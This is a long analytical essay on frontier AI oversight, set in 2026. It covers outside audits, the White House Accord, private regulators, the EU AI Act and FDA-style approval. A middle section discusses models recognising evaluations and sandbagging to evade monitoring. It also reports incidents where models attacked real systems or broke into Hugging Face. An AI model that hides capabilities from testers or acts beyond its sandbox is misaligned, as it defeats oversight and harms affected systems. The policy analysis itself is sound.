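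Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind the wider assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe in general terms what was missing.

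These are better terms than a veto, and Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible. Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can read them and punish an auditor whose evidence is poor. Nobody has that authority over METR, so the public has to rely on METR's reputation. There is also no law requiring Anthropic to give METR access.

### The White House Accord

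The American government has encouraged audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

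1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
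4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

A third-party audit of an AI company covers its internal use of AI as well as its released products, which is an advantage over rules that apply only at release. It also helps if the auditor reports to a board committee, because an auditor who reports only to the managers may have to criticise the people who hired it.

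The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Reuters reported that the companies then agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that day how they will introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

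Under the accord's deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to apply. Each company sets its own standards, so two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of protection. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. If an auditor found that a company's controls against biological misuse did not work, it could tell the board, but the accord would not stop the company from releasing the model. The published commitments also do not specify how much access the auditor gets or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

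### When a model recognises a test

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest would have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests for unintended aims or conduct.

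Good behaviour in a trial that a model identifies as a possible test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the model may have behaved the same way in any case. Excluding such trials can greatly raise the rate of dangerous behaviour that an audit cannot rule out. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). If the model identified 960 of those trials as possible tests and the auditor trusts only the other 40, the limit rises to about 3 in 40, or 7.5%, which is far too high for a model that handles millions of tasks.

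The auditor can probably still learn something from some of the 960 trials, but the model may have recognised some of the remaining 40 as tests without writing it down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic conceded in its August report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

A model may also "sandbag", or do worse on purpose in tests of ability, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic noted that people could instruct a model to do this. A dishonest company could therefore try to get a dangerous model past an auditor, and an AAL-1 auditor would have little chance of noticing. An auditor with deeper access could examine the model's internal workings or train it further on the task to bring out hidden abilities.

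More realistic tests would help, but they also carry risks. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems, and it attacked them as though they were part of the exercise. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore lead it to do real harm, as well as conceal harmful behavior from testers.

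An auditor can certify many things even if a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the model writes a working attack program during a test, it has that ability. The auditor can also confirm that the company ran the tests it reported, that customers received the version it tested and that the weights were properly protected. Filters are easier to assess than a model's motives, because testers can keep attacking them whether or not the model knows. Records of ordinary use offer some evidence of how a model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test, although rare failures are hard to find among millions of conversations.

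It is much harder to certify that a capable model will not misbehave. METR's reviewers accepted that the risk at Anthropic was low mainly because the July models could not do enough damage, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would nevertheless have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model could cause a catastrophe, they would have to estimate how likely it is to try, and evaluation awareness makes the evidence for that estimate the least reliable.

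## Private regulators supervised by government

An auditor can tell a company's board that its safeguards are weak, but usually cannot order the company to improve them. Some proposals would give that authority to private bodies supervised by the government. In a regulatory market, several private regulators would compete for AI companies' business. A self-regulatory organisation is a single private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision.

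### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed the competitive version. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, an expanded account that a law journal published in 2026, supported the idea by arguing that governments are too slow to turn general laws into technical requirements for AI and therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies. In their view, these bodies end up making political choices, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring program, without answering to voters.

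Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would decide what regulation must achieve, license several private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would work out the methods. They could write rules, monitor their clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. They might also build new technology, such as software that detects dangerous behaviour in data from a fleet of self-driving cars. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract engineers and investors whom a government agency could not.

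A private regulator could impose its own requirements, while the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would only report on a company's safeguards.

### How a private regulator could lose its licence

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The government would require "high confidence" that even the best available attacks could not make the model increase terrorists' ability to produce certain toxins. A group of government experts would decide what counts as high confidence, at first by judging each applicant's methods and later perhaps by fixed measures.

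Suppose the experts license three companies. Two employ biologists and also train AI models to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. The third uses a standard list of 5,000 questions and charges half as much. A developer hires the cheapest company, which finds two weaknesses, requires the developer to fix them and then passes the model.

The government now has to check the private regulators. Its experts test each company by attacking five models the company has passed. Three of the models passed by the cheap company give the experts real help with a toxin, and none of the others do. The government requires that company to add automated attacks to its tests within 60 days as a condition of its licence. A second check finds the same weaknesses, so the government suspends the licence and then revokes it. The company's clients must hire one of its two competitors, and the government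 must decide whether people may keep using the three models in the meantime.

All this depends on the government noticing the cheap company's mistakes. With self-driving cars, it could compare accident rates and would soon notice a regulator whose clients' cars crashed twice as often per mile as everyone else's. But biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be almost no evidence of a regulator's quality. The government would have to test the models itself by attacking them, which requires experts it struggles to recruit. Hadfield and Clark concede that their proposal would reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

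### Would companies choose the laxest regulator?

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much protection they provide, because every licensed regulator must achieve the same outcome. An employer might prefer a regulator that checks hiring software automatically to one that sends inspectors for a month. If both met the government's target, the employer's choice would not leave job applicants less protected.

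But AI companies are the customers in this market, and some will want the least demanding regulator. Suppose lax checks would bring a private regulator an extra $10 million in profit, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. Lax checks are then profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 25%. The government can raise that chance by inspecting the regulator more often, but it may hesitate to revoke the licence if the others are too small to take on that regulator's clients.

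Credit rating agencies did badly under similar incentives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to grade mortgage-backed securities, and many risky securities got top grades. Hadfield and Clark blame this failure on a lack of oversight, since the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and no government body formally supervised them. They add that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies, and that a regulator's competitors would have a reason to expose it if it cheated.

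These replies are fairly convincing for an industry with many companies but weaker for frontier AI, where there might be about as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some of them.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market for private regulators using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whatever succeeds. In their model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking. A regulator that invests in better tests may then find little to catch and earn nothing. They recommend rewarding regulators all the time, except when they miss something they should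 have found. The government would still need some way to discover what the regulators had missed.

Competition is therefore more likely to improve the rules for hiring software or self-driving cars, where there are many companies and enough failures to count, than the rules for frontier models. Private regulators could also help companies that sell in several countries. A regulator licensed by both Canada and Japan, for instance, could check a client against each country's targets, so the two governments would not have to agree on a common standard.

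### California's SB 813

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the idea to frontier developers, with competing private bodies holding them to an elevated standard of care. California's legislature was considering a similar plan at about the same time. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered companies a legal reward for submitting to a private body instead of compelling them to hire one. The bill changed a great deal before it became law:

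| | March 2025 version | June 2026 version | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the private bodies | The state attorney general | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who decides how to judge AI systems | Each private body, in a plan the attorney general may not modify | The commission, through minimum and advanced standards | Each private body proposes its methods when it applies |
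| Effect of a favourable result in court | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | None specified | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

Under the first version of the bill, companies would have been buying legal protection, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If a certified model injured someone, the attorney general could revoke the certifier's status, but the victim would already have faced the company's defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), warned that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer lawyers both opposed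 the bill.

The bill stalled in committee in May 2025, and McNerney revived it in January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). By that summer he had replaced the immunity with a seven-member standards commission (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026). The final law dropped the commission too. When the bill passed, McNerney said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026).

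Only a scheme for recognising qualified auditors remains. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. AI companies may pay these auditors at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the audit's result. Unlike a regulatory market, the scheme does not require companies to hire an auditor or set outcomes that AI systems must achieve.

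### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates securities brokers in the United States. It writes rules for them, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel its members. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public.

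The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals from brokers whom FINRA has punished. Courts may require this supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court provisionally barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold such power alone. A private AI regulator that blocked the release of a model could face the same objection.

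FINRA's members provide most of its funding, through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. The fees are compulsory, like those that fund the PCAOB, and a broker cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, as a company could in a regulatory market. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry representatives, to limit the industry's influence.

Critics still think FINRA favours the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained a power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because it works for lawyers who bring securities cases, but FINRA probably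 did not look very hard if it found no high-risk brokerage in a year.

### Hassabis's plan and the Treasury's

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. He called the previous month's export controls on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

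In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

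The industry would provide most of the money, and a substantial amount would be needed to pay for experts and computing power. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

Unlike compute thresholds, benchmark thresholds would still cover capable models when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them. But a company would learn only after training whether its model was covered, and a model that did worse on purpose might escape review. The review would also come too late to cover internal use. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a company could hand over its model the day before launch.

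Hassabis did not say who would decide when the process was effective enough to become compulsory. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted a precise timetable for ending it. Amodei would immediately give a federal agency the power to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The plan was popular with people who rarely agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who generally opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. The administration had ruled out licensing, and it could more easily accept a private body that began with volunteers and cost taxpayers little.

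Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. Including Wall Street firms could be useful because they are likely targets of AI-enabled cyberattacks and so have reason to want strict tests for that risk, though they have less reason to care about biological risks.

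The officials had not settled how the regulator would test models, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. Congress wrote that authority for the securities industry, so it would probably have to pass a new law before such a body could compel AI developers to do anything.

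### Objections to the design

The most detailed critique, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. It was written by Nguyen, the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency; Tabassi, the former chief AI adviser at NIST; and Duffy. They accept that a body like FINRA could work but think its independence needs more than a public majority on the board. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's priorities move away from the public's.

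They would separate three jobs that Hassabis gives mainly to one organisation. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of the definition of "safe". AI companies would fund shared testing equipment and software, while research institutes and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations. This is a better safeguard than a rule about board seats, because a company that helped pay for the equipment would have no influence over the definition. The outside money would be hard to find, since the plan appealed to Washington partly because the industry would pay.

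Nguyen and her two co-authors would also require companies to commit several years of funding and model access together, including access to models used only internally. Otherwise a company could withdraw after a bad result. Unlike FINRA, the body would also have to keep secrets, because its findings would attract spies and could help attackers. The critique therefore suggests public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

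In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology analyst Ben Lorica (2026) fears that private testing firms would repeat the rating agencies' mistakes, and prefers the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. That tradition is attractive, but it developed around products such as electrical appliances, whose failures engineers understand much better than those of a frontier model.

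### Chinese and open models

Hassabis wants his rules to cover frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. TechCentral, a South African news site, pointed out that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A compulsory test would give the body some influence, because Chinese companies would have to pass it to serve American customers. But a company that did not want American customers could ignore the test, as could a government building a model for its own armed forces.

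Open models are harder to control. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a frontier model without submitting it for review, the body could still download the model and test it. If the model failed, the government could forbid American cloud companies to host it. That would keep the model out of most large businesses but would not stop a criminal who already had a copy. The plan would therefore work best on American companies that keep their weights private, which are also the most willing to cooperate.

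The new body would not restrain the government either. TechCentral noted that the government would still have the export controls it used against Anthropic, so a company could pass every test and lose its product overnight. Foreign governments would have no guaranteed say. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve seats for American allies, partly because those countries are unlikely to trust a standard that American companies paid for.

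### The position in December 2026

Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year. It apparently is not operating, and the Treasury's version does not seem to have got beyond the White House review reported in July. The administration's main agreement with the industry since then, the White House Accord of September, does not create a common regulator. Each company will choose its own auditor, whereas brokers overseen by FINRA have no such choice.

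## Certification under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was the main proposal of 2023 to become binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect on different dates. The Act bans a few practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included apps that make realistic nude pictures of people without their consent. For other risky uses, the Act relies on conformity assessment, the procedure that the Future of Life Institute wanted to copy for powerful models. General-purpose models have separate rules, which do not involve certification.

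### How European product rules work

European law treats toys, lifts and medical devices roughly the same way. Legislators write essential requirements in general terms, for example that a toy must not choke a child, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that any product meeting the standard also meets the law. A maker may ignore the standard, but then has to show compliance some other way.

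For many products, the maker assesses conformity itself. For riskier ones, the law may require assessment by a notified body. This is an independent organisation, usually a private testing company, that a national government has designated for the task. The maker then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's statement that the product meets the law, and does not necessarily mean that a regulator has examined the product.

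The maker usually chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore has incentives like those of a company's auditor. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, although the notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the silicone.

### A hiring tool from design to sale

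Suppose a French company builds a program that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring, exam marking and law enforcement. The maker of a listed system can escape most of the duties by concluding that it poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasons and registers the system. A program that evaluates individual applicants does not qualify for this exemption, so the company has to take these steps:

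1. It looks for risks, such as that the program has learned from an employer's past decisions to rank women lower.
2. It checks the training data for such bias, makes the program keep records of its use, and lets recruiters overrule the ranking.
3. It tests the program's accuracy and security, and writes up the results in a technical file.
4. Its own staff compare the file with the legal requirements. Under the procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a copy of that part of the Act, they also check the company's quality management and confirm that the development process matches the file.
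5. It signs the declaration, adds the CE mark, enters the program in a European database and starts selling it.

No outsider has to examine the program before an employer buys it. The company also has a lot of discretion over the test. If the program shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, the company must consider whether that is discriminatory, but the Act sets no maximum gap. A national authority can later demand the file, test the program and take it off the market. If the company substantially modifies the program, it must repeat the assessment.

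Self-assessment is the rule for seven of the eight areas on the list, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Biometrics, such as facial recognition, is the exception:

| What the company sells | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| A system for hiring, credit scoring or another listed use outside biometrics | The maker | December 2027 |
| A biometric system | The maker if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
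| A safety component in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | August 2028 |
| A general-purpose model | The developer, under separate rules | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

When a biometric system needs an outside assessment and the police or immigration authorities will use it, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The European Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

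The makers of most high-risk AI in Europe will issue a supplier's declaration that their product meets the Act's requirements, without certification by an outside body. A biased hiring program can do considerable damage to the people it rejects, and the Act depends heavily on national authorities to find such programs after they go on sale. Rejected applicants will rarely be able to help, because they can't see how the program ranked anyone else.

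### Late standards and later deadlines

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission asked for the technical standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but according to the law firm Freshfields, they were not going to be ready for the deadline. Several governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise makers and designate notified bodies.

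The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the older product laws. This would spare a maker of medical devices from following two sets of standards, but it gives more work to standards bodies that are already late.

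Without standards, the maker of a hiring program would have to decide for itself what phrases like "appropriate" accuracy mean. The maker of a facial recognition system would have to hire a notified body, because it could assess its own system only if it applied the standards. A delay was therefore reasonable, although sixteen months is a long time for job applicants to wait for protection.

The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. If the French company starts selling its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version indefinitely without an assessment. The rules would apply only if the company significantly changed the design, though a program meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most software changes often, so many makers will lose this exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives makers a reason to put off a major redesign, even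 one that would make the program fairer.

### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended use, an approach poorly suited to general-purpose models. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties directly on the developers of such models. Member governments were reluctant from the outset, according to CSIS. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk came from applications and not from the technology. France and Germany also did not want to burden their own promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

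The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties, and the governments got broad wording that left the details to a code of practice. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, carry four more duties:

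- to evaluate the model
- to assess and reduce its systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model against theft and other attacks

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which makes the European rule more flexible than California's.

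The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capability.

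### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, had led the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation, and the chapter develops several of that paper's ideas, such as lighter tests at set points and closer scrutiny before release.

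A company that signs must examine each model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. Samwald and colleagues specify that the evaluators should get enough computing power and, if they need it, the version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. These terms are much better than those the outside experts had for GPT-4.

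Under one of two exemptions, a company need not hire outsiders if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which broadly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no new features that would increase the risk. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, so some older models that never went through a comparable assessment can still serve as the reference. The exemption mostly helps companies behind the frontier, because a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than earlier models could not honestly use it.

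The other exemption applies if the company searches for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty. In 2025 this was a plausible excuse. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, noted that few organisations could do rigorous assessments. It is less plausible for companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have since promised the White House to hire outside auditors or evaluators by the end of 2026.

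Outside testing was the most disputed part of the chapter. The Decoder reported that the first draft named the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, as a possible tester before release. Companies objected, correctly, that the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, Bengio replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

The code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

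### Why this is not approval

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model that exceeds the threshold. It notifies the Commission, tests the model, has outsiders test it and concludes that the risks are acceptable. It reports this to the AI Office and releases the model. It never applies for permission, so the office has no application to refuse. The outside evaluators cannot veto the release, and their findings are only part of the evidence the company considers.

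The office also has little time to object. Under the code, a company must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the office access within five business days of finalizing it. If a new signatory used all the time allowed, officials would have about a week to read the framework before the release. The company need not submit its report on the model itself until the day of release.

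In the July 2023 paper's terms, Europe has chosen a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine companies, but has not gone as far as licensing. Such a supervisor can make a company change or withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can do much less about an open model.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, examine the models itself and have them restricted or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

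According to CSIS, developers who sign the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other harm within fifteen. California's law covers only much larger catastrophes or critical safety incidents, so the AI Office will probably receive reports of more incidents.

The July amendment also made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office would supervise a hiring program that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same program if the French company built it on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income, or about €1.4 million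 for a company with an income of €10 billion a year. The European Parliament and Council let the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

The office needs enough experts to use these powers. In 2025, those who led the drafting of the code thought the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted the Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which pays salaries that are unusually high for government and sends recruiters to California.

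### Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Office's first important test may come from the summer's accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed its own incidents during cybersecurity tests. The office sent both companies questions in October and received the latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

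On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model is on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. This is a bold interpretation, since a company does not put a model on the market by losing control of it. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale, because its developer must then also assess the risks that arise from its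 development. If a court rejected both arguments, the Act would hardly cover a model that a company tests or uses only internally, however dangerous.

### Is the Act too strict or too weak?

The European Parliament and Council gave some support to the complaint that the Act burdens companies too much. They wrote that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", and blamed delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. The burden is worst for a small company with a single high-risk product, which must write a long technical file without knowing what an inspector will accept. The amendment allows simpler paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also reduces overlap with other laws, notably for machinery.

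The same complaint is weak coming from frontier developers. Evaluations and a few weeks of outside testing cost little compared with developing a leading model, and most of these companies had already promised similar work. They have better reason to worry about uncertainty, since a company can follow the whole code and still face an investigation. President Trump objects instead that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. Most frontier developers are American, so almost any strict enforcement will look that way to him.

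Critics who think the Act checks too little can point to the hiring program, which can be sold once its maker declares that it complies, and to frontier developers, who set their own limits for catastrophic risk. Defenders can reply that large fines make false declarations expensive. This reply is fairly good for hiring software, because an authority can test a suspect program and order the maker to fix it, but poor for a model that could help to cause a pandemic, because a fine of 3% of turnover would come after the deaths. For such models, the AI Office would need the power to delay a release until it had read the evidence, and the Act does not give it that power.

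## Medicines: approval by the Food and Drug Administration

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. Europe's AI Office has no such power. The FDA's system is the best-known form of approval regulation, and Gary Marcus had it in mind when he asked the Senate for safety reviews of AI. Congress built it over more than fifty years, and the main steps followed disasters.

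### How the FDA gained its powers

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited companies from selling mislabelled or adulterated medicines across state lines. A company did not have to show the government anything before it sold a drug. Officials had to prove in court that a label was false and, if the false claim was about a cure, that the seller meant to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history from the FDA's magazine, gives the example of Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who promoted an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. Barlett won his case even though the government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract.

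In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models much as aviation authorities approve aircraft. The medicine killed 107 people, many of them children. Yet the company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

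Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing the company could sell the drug. OpenAI's 2026 plan for federal testing includes a similar approval by default.

The 1938 Act was in force when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked the application because the testing was inadequate. But the law hardly regulated experimental use. Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that doctors in the United States had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten women who took these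 tablets early in pregnancy had deformed babies. An AI company could likewise cause harm before approval by giving a model to thousands of "testers".

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Besides proving that a drug was safe, companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that it worked. The FDA gained control over human trials, and patients had to give informed consent. Congress also abolished approval by default, so a company had to wait for the agency to approve its drug.

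After complaints about the wait for approval, Congress made drug companies pay fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency promised in return to meet targets for review times. The fees paid for a 60% increase in review staff, according to Meadows. Fees now supply around half of the agency's budget, which was about $8 billion in 2023. They are compulsory, like the fees that brokers pay to FINRA, but the industry still has some influence because Congress must renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates the targets with the companies beforehand.

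### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

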